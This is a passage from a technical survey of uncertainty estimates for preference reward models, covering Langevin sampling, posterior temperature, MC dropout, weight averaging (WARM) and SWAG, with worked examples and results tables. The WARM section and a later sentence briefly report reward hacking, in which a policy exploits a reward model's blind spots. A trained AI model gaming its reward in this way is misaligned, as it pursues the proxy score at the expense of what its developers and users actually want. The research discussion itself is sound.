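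They compared each method's averaged predictions with HMC's in two ways. Agreement is the percentage of test images on which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. They repeated the comparison on corrupted copies of the test images, with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage:

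| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
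| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The agreement figures for HMC compare one chain with the other two, so they are roughly the best score another method could get. On ordinary images, SGLD scores only 2.5 points lower than HMC, and the ensemble does as well as SGLD without Langevin noise. On corrupted images, SGLD scores 8 points lower than HMC. SGLD's approximation is therefore worse on unfamiliar inputs, which a policy tends to produce as it trains against a reward model.

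Both measures compare averaged predictions, not error bars, so a method could match HMC in this table and still misjudge how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. HMC itself is not guaranteed to have converged. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign of convergence problems in the predictions, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different chains.

### Why the more exact posterior was less accurate

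A sampler closer to the true posterior isn't necessarily more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. On the corrupted images, HMC got 70.9% right and SGLD got 78.8%, and even a single SGD network matched HMC. SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps agreed with HMC more often than plain SGLD did, but it was less accurate on these images.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the data leave undetermined. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each HMC sample therefore has random weights there. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, those random weights affect the prediction. Ordinary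 training with a Gaussian prior pulls the unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

The same thing happens whenever input features are linearly dependent throughout the training data, for example when two features always rise and fall together. Averaging over samples doesn't undo the damage, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters.

The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores is the exact counterpart of the black corner. If the constant has an independent Gaussian prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. A long SGLD run would let it drift as far as the prior allows, which would widen the error bar on every response's score but not on the gaps between scores. An undetermined weight on a feature the raters never saw, such as text in an unusual script, would also widen the error bar on the gap between two answers' scores when only one answer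 has that feature.

An error bar should be wide when the data leave a weight undetermined. But the prior sets how wide, and developers usually choose the prior for convenience. Some evidence suggests that the extra spread is useful. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues used each method's confidence to separate images like those the classifier was trained on from photographs of house numbers. HMC did this slightly better than the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85, but it was worse at classifying corrupted images. A detector designed to recognise unfamiliar images reached 0.99.

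### Posterior temperature

Researchers often sample from a deliberately altered posterior:

p_T(θ) ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

The true posterior has temperature T = 1. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. In SGLD, the variance of the added noise is multiplied by T, so at T = 0 SGLD becomes plain SGD.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the true posterior predicted worse than a single SGD network. They used a variant of SGLD with momentum on CIFAR-10 and on sentiment in film reviews. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly once the temperature T fell below 0.1, and calibration also improved. On the reviews, the best values of T were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They pointed out that a cold posterior counts the evidence more than once. At T = 0.01,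 the sampler treats 60,000 comparisons as if there were 6 million, and it also sharpens the prior.

They listed earlier papers that had used low temperatures, some by accident, and knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. Their checks suggested that the sampler was working properly, which would mean the problem was in the prior or the likelihood.

Izmailov and colleagues disagreed in their HMC study. On the film reviews, HMC was most accurate at T = 1 and beat both SGD and an ensemble. They attributed most of the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without it. Augmented copies act like extra data, so a sharper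 posterior is arguably appropriate when a developer uses them.

They also noted that SGLD with a fixed step spreads too widely, which could make cooling look beneficial. The calculation above shows how. At temperature T, the settled variance is about (T + α)/(NA). If batch noise makes α equal to 0.9 in the steep direction, then T = 0.1 gives the right variance there. But in the flat direction α is only 0.009, so the same cooling shrinks the standard deviation to about a third of the correct value. A developer who judged the result on familiar pairs would see an improvement, because the footnote weight hardly affects those pairs.

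*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) offers another explanation. It argues that common priors overestimate the label noise in academic image datasets, which are well labelled, so a low temperature better reflects the belief that labelling the same image again would teach us little. This gives much less reason to lower the temperature for a reward model, because raters often disagree about the same pair.

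The question is still open, though the newest evidence points more to the sampling method. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods, though not SGLD, on three image datasets without augmentation. Cooling helped a great deal when the method approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, but mattered much less for groups of networks that repel one another during training. Swapping one simple prior for another had little effect. So augmentation can't be the whole explanation, and the temperature that gives the best predictions depends partly on the approximation's errors. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on validation data.

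That is sensible advice for prediction, but it changes what an error bar means. In the quadratic bowl, every standard deviation is proportional to √T. Cooling to T = 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of the ten-footnote bonus from 0.41 to 0.041. The bonus of 0.4 then looks certain, because it is nearly ten standard deviations from zero, even though the data haven't changed. If a developer picked T because it gave the best predictions on held-out pairs, the error bar no longer describes the uncertainty that remains after seeing the comparisons. It has been tuned to familiar inputs, and the tuning doesn't test whether it is wide enough for unfamiliar ones.

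Choosing T for robustness doesn't work reliably either. In the HMC study, a temperature of 0.001 raised a small digit classifier's accuracy on noisy images to that of SGD. But in the paper on covariate shift, Izmailov and colleagues tested T = 0.01 on a wider range of corruptions. The lower temperature helped with some kinds of noise, hurt on digits with altered brightness or added stripes, and gave at most a marginal improvement on average.

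### Sampling from language models

None of the HMC comparison, the regressions and the temperature experiments used preference data, and running thousands of passes over a whole language model is out of reach for most developers. One way to cut the cost is to sample only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it. As *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out, the corrected matrix is

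W + (a/r) · BA

where a is a fixed scale, r is a small rank, and B and A are thin matrices with r columns and r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Standard LoRA training produces one adapter and no information about uncertainty. *Bayesian-LoRA* itself fits an approximate distribution over the adapter directly, without Langevin noise.

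*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Langevin sampling to the adapter. It addresses gradient noise that is occasionally very large and varies with the parameters, whereas the calculation above assumed constant variance. It considers alternatives including an ensemble of ten separately trained adapters and a Gaussian fitted around a single adapter. The paper distinguishes its aim from that of BayesTune, an earlier method that used Langevin sampling to decide which weights to fine-tune. BayesTune's samples don't describe uncertainty about the final adapter.

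Adapter sampling on a reward model would explore only the reward functions that a low-rank correction to one frozen model can express. If that model learned a wrong representation of, say, source reliability in pretraining, and the correction can't fix it, every sample will share the mistake and the error bar won't reflect it. The adapter also has the same rescaling symmetry as the small u·w network, so the spread has to be measured on the scores, not the weights.

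SGLD also has a use in language models that has nothing to do with error bars. Singular learning theory, the mathematical study of models with flat directions, uses it to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of how freely the weights can vary around one trained solution without raising the loss. If θ* stands for the trained weights, the sampler targets a density proportional to

exp(−Nβ · L(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖²)

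The second term pulls the samples back towards θ*, with a strength γ that the researcher chooses. The estimate is Nβ times the difference between the samples' average loss and the loss at θ*. When γ is small, a direction contributes ½ if the loss grows with the square of the distance from θ*, ¼ if it grows with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is perfectly flat. Researchers usually set β to 1/log N, which gives a temperature of about 11 for 60,000 examples, far above the true posterior's temperature of 1.

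The spread of these samples does not measure uncertainty about the reward. In a direction that the data leave completely open, their variance is 1/γ, so the researcher's choice of γ determines the error bar. The samples also stay close to one solution, when very different ones may fit the data equally well. Suppose that in nearly every training pair the correct answer was also the longer one. One network could fit the data by scoring length, and another by scoring correctness. Samples held near the first network will all reward length, to slightly different degrees, and will all score a long wrong answer above a short right one. Their error bar will be narrow, even though a reward function that ranks those two answers the other way fits the training comparisons just as well.

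A sampler that starts from a single solution can still explore widely. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues compared how much predictions varied within each chain with how much they varied across chains. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, one chain captured nearly all the variation. The good solutions formed connected regions, and HMC could move through them to networks that made quite different predictions. But HMC needed tens of thousands of full-dataset gradients to draw each sample, and nothing pulled it back to its starting point.

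## Dropout at prediction time

Langevin sampling needs hundreds of passes through the data before its spread is close to the posterior's. With dropout, a developer can get an error bar from one trained network by repeating the prediction a few times.

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the remaining units by 1 − p, which keeps the layer's average output unchanged. The random choice of which units to drop, called the mask, changes at each step, so the network can't rely heavily on any one unit. Dropout normally stops when training ends.

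Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. Their procedure, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, passes the same input through the network many times with a new dropout mask each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the error bar. They used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

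### The link to a posterior

The justification comes from variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In this family, all the weights leaving a unit are zero with probability p and take fixed, trainable values otherwise. Call such a distribution q. Up to a constant, the KL divergence from q to the posterior is

−(average over q of log p(data | weights)) + KL(q ‖ prior)

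Every mask is a draw from q, so training with dropout already estimates the first term. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1/l², the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which developers know as weight decay. For a classifier, or a reward model trained on choices, the two match when the weight decay coefficient is

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2N)

With 60,000 comparisons, p = 0.1 and l = 1, that is 0.0000075.

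The argument assumes a mask before every layer of weights, very wide layers, and weight decay that corresponds to a sensible prior. Reward models don't always meet these conditions. The dropout model in *RewardUQ* has a single dropout layer and no weight decay. Without weight decay, λ is zero, so the formula gives an l of zero, which corresponds to a prior of infinite variance.

*Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes* (2018) raises a more basic objection, that the quantity being minimised is not well defined. The masks allow only a finite number of weight settings, while the posterior spreads over a continuum, so the KL divergence is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by blurring each weight with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is about 10⁻³³. The divergence from the prior then includes roughly 75 nats per weight. This constant doesn't affect training, but it means the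 best q in this family can still be very far from the posterior.

The early results still looked good. On ten regression datasets, MC dropout gave the observed values a higher average log probability than two rival approximate Bayesian methods did. But on one of these datasets, Boston house prices, the same network without dropout scored −2.59, close to the better rival's −2.57, while MC dropout scored −2.46. The predictions also included a constant amount of label noise, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data, and this constant may explain much of the good score.

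### An error bar that more data does not shrink

Suppose the last layer of a reward model computes the score r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are features from earlier layers and the wᵢ are weights. Dropout multiplies each term by 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and by zero otherwise. This multiplier has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/(1 − p), so its variance is p/(1 − p). The units drop out independently, which gives

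variance of r = p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ²

The number of training examples, N, doesn't appear in the formula for the dropout variance. If a developer copies the dataset ten times, the average loss doesn't change, so training finds the same weights and the dropout variance stays the same. The posterior variance, which is 1/(NA) for a weight with curvature A, falls tenfold. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Osband and colleagues, states the result for any network architecture but calls it "somewhat contrived". Copies add no new evidence, but 540,000 new comparisons from the same source would, and they would also leave the average loss and the dropout spread nearly unchanged. The weight decay formula does contain N, but following it only weakens the penalty as data accumulate, which lets the weights grow slightly.

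Return to the footnote weight of 0.04, which has a curvature of 0.01. Suppose a second feature has a curvature of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and an answer has ten footnotes and three units of the second feature. With p = 0.1, the standard deviations are:

| Feature | Contribution to score | Posterior | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnotes | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Second feature | 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.50 |

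Dropout gives a wider error bar to the contribution that the data firmly establish than to the one that could easily be zero. Both contributions, like every other, are exactly three dropout standard deviations from zero, because the number of standard deviations is √((1 − p)/p), which depends only on the dropout rate p.

Osband had made a related criticism in 2016. He argued that MC dropout estimates risk rather than uncertainty, according to Yang and Yee's (2023) summary in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*. Risk here is aleatoric, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. The dropout spread also persists with more data, although it doesn't measure disagreement among raters.

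The spread also depends on how the network happens to store a score. Here are three ways for the last layer to produce the footnote bonus of 0.4:

| Source of the bonus | Dropout standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5.0 from one unit and −4.6 from another | 2.3 |
| 0.4 from one unit | 0.13 |
| 0.004 from each of 100 units | 0.013 |

With dropout off, the three arrangements all give the same score to a given answer. Training with dropout favours the last arrangement because noise in the score raises the loss. A network with spare units can therefore learn to make the dropout masks have almost no effect on the score.

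Dropout had mixed results in early work on value functions. In a simple simulated world, Gal and Ghahramani's agent used dropout to decide when to explore. It reached a reward of 1 after 25 batches, while an agent that explored at random took 175 batches. But *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that the same idea did worse than the standard method on four Atari games, and sometimes worse than random play. The paper describes the randomness as deficient and notes that dropout can produce many models that are almost the same.

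### Learned dropout rates and other replies

The obvious fix is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) argues that good calibration requires this, and fits the rate by variational inference along with the other parameters. Earlier work had searched over a grid of rates, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

The linear example shows how far this can help. If the prior is wide and the loss is quadratic, the best rate for a single weight minimises

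½Aw² × p/(1 − p) − H(p)/N

The first term is the extra loss caused by the masks. The second term favours randomness through H(p), the entropy of the mask, but less strongly as N grows. For the footnote weight, the minimum is at p = 0.28, which gives the bonus a standard deviation of 0.25. This is closer to the posterior's 0.41 than the 0.13 produced by a fixed rate of 0.1.

But with ten times the data and the same weight, the best rate drops to 0.008. The variance falls about fiftyfold instead of tenfold, so the standard deviation is 0.035, compared with 0.13 for the posterior. For the second feature, the best rate is practically zero even with 60,000 comparisons, so its error bar vanishes. A dropout layer normally has one rate for all its units. If these two weights shared a rate, the second would force it to zero and remove the error bar on footnotes too.

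Another reply is that many uses only need the error bars to be in the right order. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's estimates of mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, fell within a fairly narrow range. According to the paper, this might be enough for picking the most uncertain example, but its work also required good absolute values, so it used another method. A system that sends a case to a person whenever uncertainty passes a fixed threshold also needs good absolute values. In the table of two features above, the error bars are also in the wrong order.

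*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) is more favourable to dropout, which it compares to the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model to resampled versions of the data. On this view, dropout's error bars are often well calibrated because each mask hides some of what the network learned, much as resampling leaves out some examples. The analogy helps intuition, but it fails on the point most important here, because the dropout spread at a fixed rate doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, as the spread from a real bootstrap does.

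*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) goes further than Osband and argues that dropout changes the Bayesian model itself. In test problems with exact solutions, dropout's predictive distribution gave the true model zero probability. The footnote weight shows how this can happen. At p = 0.1, each pass sets the weight to either 0 or 0.044, so if its true value is 0.04, no pass will ever use it.

### A policy's implicit reward

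Dropout can also produce an error bar without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the usual RLHF objective, whose probability for a response y to a prompt x is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β), where π_ref is the starting model and β the drift penalty. Solving for the reward gives

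r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

π is the trained policy, and Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Any policy trained this way therefore has an implicit reward. Suppose training raises the log probability of the four plain sentences about the sky by 12 and lowers that of the page on Rayleigh scattering by 10. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is 2.2, so the implied probability that a rater prefers the short answer is again 0.90.

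*RewardUQ* includes a version of this, which it credits to Mehta and colleagues. A dropout layer sits just before the output layer, which turns the network's final features into word probabilities. Training draws a new mask for each comparison. At prediction time, 20 masks give 20 values of the implicit reward, and the standard deviation of those values is the error bar.

The earlier objection applies here because the output layer is linear in the features that the masks act on. There are two further problems. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. If the masks shift each token's log probability independently and by similar amounts, an 800-token answer gets an error bar four times as wide as a 50-token answer, regardless of how well we know the raters' views on long answers. Each masked policy also has its own unknown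 Z(x), so the spread for a single response depends on the convention of leaving that term out. Applying the same masks to two responses and measuring the spread of the gap between them avoids this second problem.

Even a perfect error bar on the implicit reward would not measure uncertainty about the goal that the policy pursues.

### Dropout against ensembles

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compared dropout with ensembles in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their system could choose which pairs of clips to have labelled from a fixed set of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and traffic. It learned a reward from the labels, then used that reward to train a policy on the recordings. The ensemble was seven networks trained from different seeds, and the dropout version was one network with dropout on its last layer, run 30 times per prediction.

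Two rules used these samples to choose pairs. The first picked the pair with the most disagreement, defined as f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of samples that rank the first clip higher. The second picked the pair with the highest mutual information between the label and the reward parameters. A third option picked pairs at random. In the main tests, a program labeled the pairs using the true reward.

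The researchers concentrated on five tasks where an uninformative reward produced much worse policies than the true one. A score of 100 below matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy. All figures are averages over three seeds:

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
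| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Dropout did worse than random choice in nine of its ten results. Ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks, though the paper's discussion says it did so on all five.

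Despite these results, the questions chosen by dropout disagreement were probably not bad ones. After ten rounds of questions, the reward learned from them was more accurate on held-out pairs than the one learned from random pairs in all six environments tested, and about as accurate as those learned with ensembles. The policies in the table came from one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, dropout did better overall than ensembles, but the scores were still erratic. In the medium maze, dropout disagreement scored 1.6 and the ensemble's information rule scored 115.4. With only three seeds, the ranking of policies is weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty.

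In a small trial, six people each labelled 100 pairs from the medium maze. The policies' average raw score was 119.8 when pairs were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by ensemble disagreement, but 105.8 and 109.6 with the two dropout rules. The true reward gave 134.6. None of these experiments tested whether a dropout error bar matched the size of the reward model's error.

Later work has applied MC dropout to language models. *RewardUQ* lists two recent examples, one that uses it to choose which comparisons to collect and one that uses it to decide how much weight each comparison gets in training. In *RewardUQ*'s own tests, dropout was about as well calibrated as the other methods.

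### Switching dropout on after training

Many developers now train large language models without dropout, but Gal and Ghahramani's argument covers networks trained with it. They note that a dropout rate of zero in training corresponds to a distribution q over the weights that puts all its probability on a single setting. Adding dropout to a finished model is easy, and the spread in its repeated predictions looks like an error bar, but that spread comes from a distribution over the weights that training never fitted to the data.

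They measure how sensitive a score is to dropped units. In the linear head, the variance is still p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ², but training did not discourage large contributions that cancel, such as the 5.0 and −4.6 in the earlier table. A network that stored the footnote bonus that way would have an error bar of 2.3 on a bonus of 0.4. In a deep network, the average over masks can also differ from the ordinary score, because the later layers were never trained with missing inputs.

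Fine-tuning the reward model with dropout before its last layer, as *RewardUQ* does, is a partial remedy because the last layer adapts to the masks. But the layers below it are the same in every pass, so the error bar leaves out uncertainty about the features they compute. As always with MC dropout, the passes all come from one trained network, which is why *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) classes the method as an approximation to a single peak of the posterior. The passes can therefore all share that network's mistakes, as can Langevin samples held near one solution.

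Dropout also requires choosing a rate. *RewardUQ* used validation data to choose 0.05 for some base models and 0.1 for others. With the same weights, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 widens every error bar by 45%. Choosing the rate on familiar pairs has the same weakness as choosing a posterior's temperature on them.

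## Weight averaging with and without a spread

Weight averaging needs several sets of weights, which a developer saves during one training run or collects from separate runs, whereas dropout makes many networks from one set. The developer can average the sets into a single model and discard them, or average them and also record how much they differed. Only the second procedure can give an error bar, though both are called weight averaging.

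### Averaging into a single model

In stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which dates from 2018, the developer continues training an already trained network at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions, and averages the weights along the way. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) repeats the usual explanation of why this helps, which is that ordinary SGD ends near the edge of the region of good solutions, while the average is closer to the centre, where a difference between training and test data does less harm.

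*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) applied weight averaging to reward models. It fine-tunes several reward models, all derived from one pretrained language model, on the same preference data. The runs see the data in different orders, use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates, and start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run. The WARM model is the plain average of the final weights, and it takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

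The average of two good networks is often a bad one. In the small network from earlier, which predicts y as u·w·x, the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have a product of 6, but their average is (0, 0), which always predicts zero. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay closer together. The settings (2, 3) and (2.2, 2.7) have products of 6 and 5.94, and their average has a product of 5.985. Ramé and colleagues rely on linear mode connectivity, which means that at any point on the straight line between two sets of weights, accuracy is at least as high as the matching weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They confirmed this for reward models on unfamiliar test data. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they share their random starting weights.

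The WARM experiments used text summarisation. A policy trained against WARM beat a policy trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by what the paper calls a preference oracle. A separate control reward, tracked during policy training, rose and later fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models raised the control reward and delayed the fall.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that WARM is less affected by mistaken labels than an ensemble that averages predictions. Each run memorises the mistakes in its own way, so averaging the weights reduces the memorisation that averaging the predictions would preserve.

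### Why a sturdier score is not an error bar

Suppose three reward models give each footnote weights of 0.08, 0.04 and 0, so their bonuses for ten footnotes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The averaged model has a weight of 0.04 and gives a bonus of 0.4. Three models that all had a weight of 0.04 would produce the same average, so once the developer discards the separate models, they can't tell the two cases apart. Keeping the models would let the developer measure how much they disagree, but it would require the extra memory and compute of an ordinary ensemble, which WARM is meant to avoid.

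Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the runs share. WARM works only because its members share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining limits how much reward models differ. So the shared pretraining that makes averaging possible also makes shared errors more likely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes that weight-averaged reward models are more robust to distribution shift, but that a policy can still exploit their blind spots.

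### How SWAG keeps the spread

Maddox and colleagues extended SWA to SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which fits a Gaussian to the saved weights and treats it as an approximate posterior. It works as follows:

1. Start from a trained network and continue with SGD at a constant learning rate.
2. Save a snapshot of the weights, θᵢ, at regular intervals, usually once per pass through the data.
3. Keep running averages of the weights and of their squares. After T snapshots, the average of the weights is the SWA solution, θ_SWA. For each weight, the average square minus the squared average gives a variance. These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag.
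4. For each of the last K snapshots, store its deviation from the running average as a column of a matrix D.

The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance

½ Σ_diag + DDᵀ / (2(K − 1))

To draw a sample, the developer computes

θ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

Here z₁ contains one standard Gaussian draw per weight, and z₂ contains K draws in total. The z₁ term moves each weight independently. The z₂ term adds a random mixture of the stored deviations, so weights that moved together during training also move together in the samples. In most of their image experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, saved one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160, and averaged the predictions of 30 samples. For a reward model, the error bar would be the spread of the samples' scores.

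The factors of one half are needed because both parts contain the variance of each weight. They also roughly halve the correlations between weights, because only the DDᵀ part contains correlations. For example, two weights with a correlation of −0.9 among the snapshots have a correlation of about −0.45 in SWAG's samples.

SWAG has to store K + 2 copies of the weights. With K = 20 and a reward model of 8 billion parameters, that is 176 billion numbers.

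Maddox and colleagues checked how well SWAG's Gaussian fits the posterior by plotting the loss along the directions in which the Gaussian is widest. The two matched very closely there. They warn that this is little evidence of a good fit in other directions, because SGD's path covers only a tiny part of the weight space, and they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along a random direction.

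### The schedule sets the width

SWAG can record only the jitter that SGD produces, which tends to be too narrow where the data constrain the weights least. The learning rate and the number of snapshots also change its width. Take the two weights with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 again, with 60,000 pairs, batches of 64 and the favourable assumption that C = A. Suppose the developer waits for the jitter to settle and then saves one snapshot per pass. The table shows the typical standard deviation that SWAG's diagonal part would record, and the error bar on the bonus of 0.4 for ten footnotes:

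| Learning rate | Snapshots | Steep direction | Flat direction (footnotes) | Error bar on the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0042 | 10 | 0.0054 | 0.0020 | 0.020 |
| 0.0042 | 100 | 0.0057 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 0.042 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0.042 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| True posterior | | 0.0041 | 0.041 | 0.41 |

The data and the loss are the same in every row, yet the error bar varies ninefold. The bonus is 20 standard deviations from zero in the first row and just over two in the fourth. A higher learning rate widens the jitter. More snapshots help in the flat direction because the footnote weight moves slowly there. At the lower rate, consecutive snapshots have a correlation of 0.96, so ten of them cover only a small part of the range. No row has the correct spread in both directions. In the fourth, the spread is more than four times the correct width in the steep direction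 and less than half the correct width in the flat one.

Saving snapshots more often is a poor substitute for a longer run. Ten snapshots within a single pass at the lower rate would give an error bar of about 0.0065, which is roughly 60 times too narrow.

Theory alone doesn't determine which learning rate to use. Maddox and colleagues used Mandt and colleagues' formula to compute the best rate for two image classifiers and got about 4, whereas a practical rate is 0.1. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the loss has positive curvature everywhere, but for one trained network the curvature ranged from −272 to 3,580. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the rate that gives the best likelihood on validation data. As with posterior temperature, this tunes the width of the spread to familiar inputs.

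### Calibration on language models

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024), Onal, Flöge and colleagues avoided the storage problem by applying SWAG only to LoRA adapters. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions. They also tested a five-member version of MultiSWAG, which trains several networks separately, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and averages the predictions of networks sampled from all the Gaussians.

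The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The other columns are question sets that the models did not train on. The ARC questions are also about science and are closer to the training data than the law and computer science questions:

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Law | Computer science |
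|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.1 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 11.4 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| SWA | 14.9 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| SWAG | 4.8 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 4.7 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SWA was more accurate than the single network on all five sets, but much worse calibrated. On OpenBookQA, it got 81.2% right, compared with 77.9% for the single network, but its calibration error was 14.9, compared with 9.1. WARM may not have this problem, because it averages separate runs instead of snapshots from a single run, but a more robust reward model doesn't necessarily give better probabilities.

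Sampling from the Gaussian fixed the calibration on familiar questions, but SWAG was still worse calibrated than the single network on all four unfamiliar sets. Onal and colleagues consider ECE noisy and put more weight on the average log loss, which shows the same pattern. MultiSWAG did much better, with a lower ECE than the single network on every set except computer science.

Much of that improvement seems to come from training several networks. Onal and colleagues also measured how well each method's uncertainty, taken as the entropy of its averaged prediction, separated unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Across the four unfamiliar sets, SWAG's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, below the single network's 0.78 to 0.92. MultiSWAG reached 0.92, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.78. Five SWA models with no Gaussian around them reached 0.92, 0.87, 0.96 and 0.78, so the Gaussians added almost nothing to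 detection. The plain ensemble did better than both on all four sets.

### Intervals that miss most observations

These calibration figures test the averaged prediction, not the width of an error bar. For that, the regression benchmark by Staber and Da Veiga is more direct, because it counts how often 95% intervals contain the test observations. They tried ten step sizes for SWAG and for ensembles of 200 networks. These are the best coverages that each method reached at any of them:

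| Problem | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test inputs like the training inputs | 20% | 95% |
| 2. No training inputs in the middle of the range | 27% | 96% |
| 3. Only two training inputs in the middle | 75% | 94% |
| 4. Test inputs between and beyond separate training regions | 54% | 41% |

On the first problem, SWAG's predictions were as accurate as the ensemble's, but its intervals missed four in five observations even at its widest useful setting. At its most accurate step size, the intervals contained only 3%. SWAG was still among the closest methods to the posterior by two standard measures of distance, so a developer who relied on those measures would not have noticed how few observations the intervals contained.

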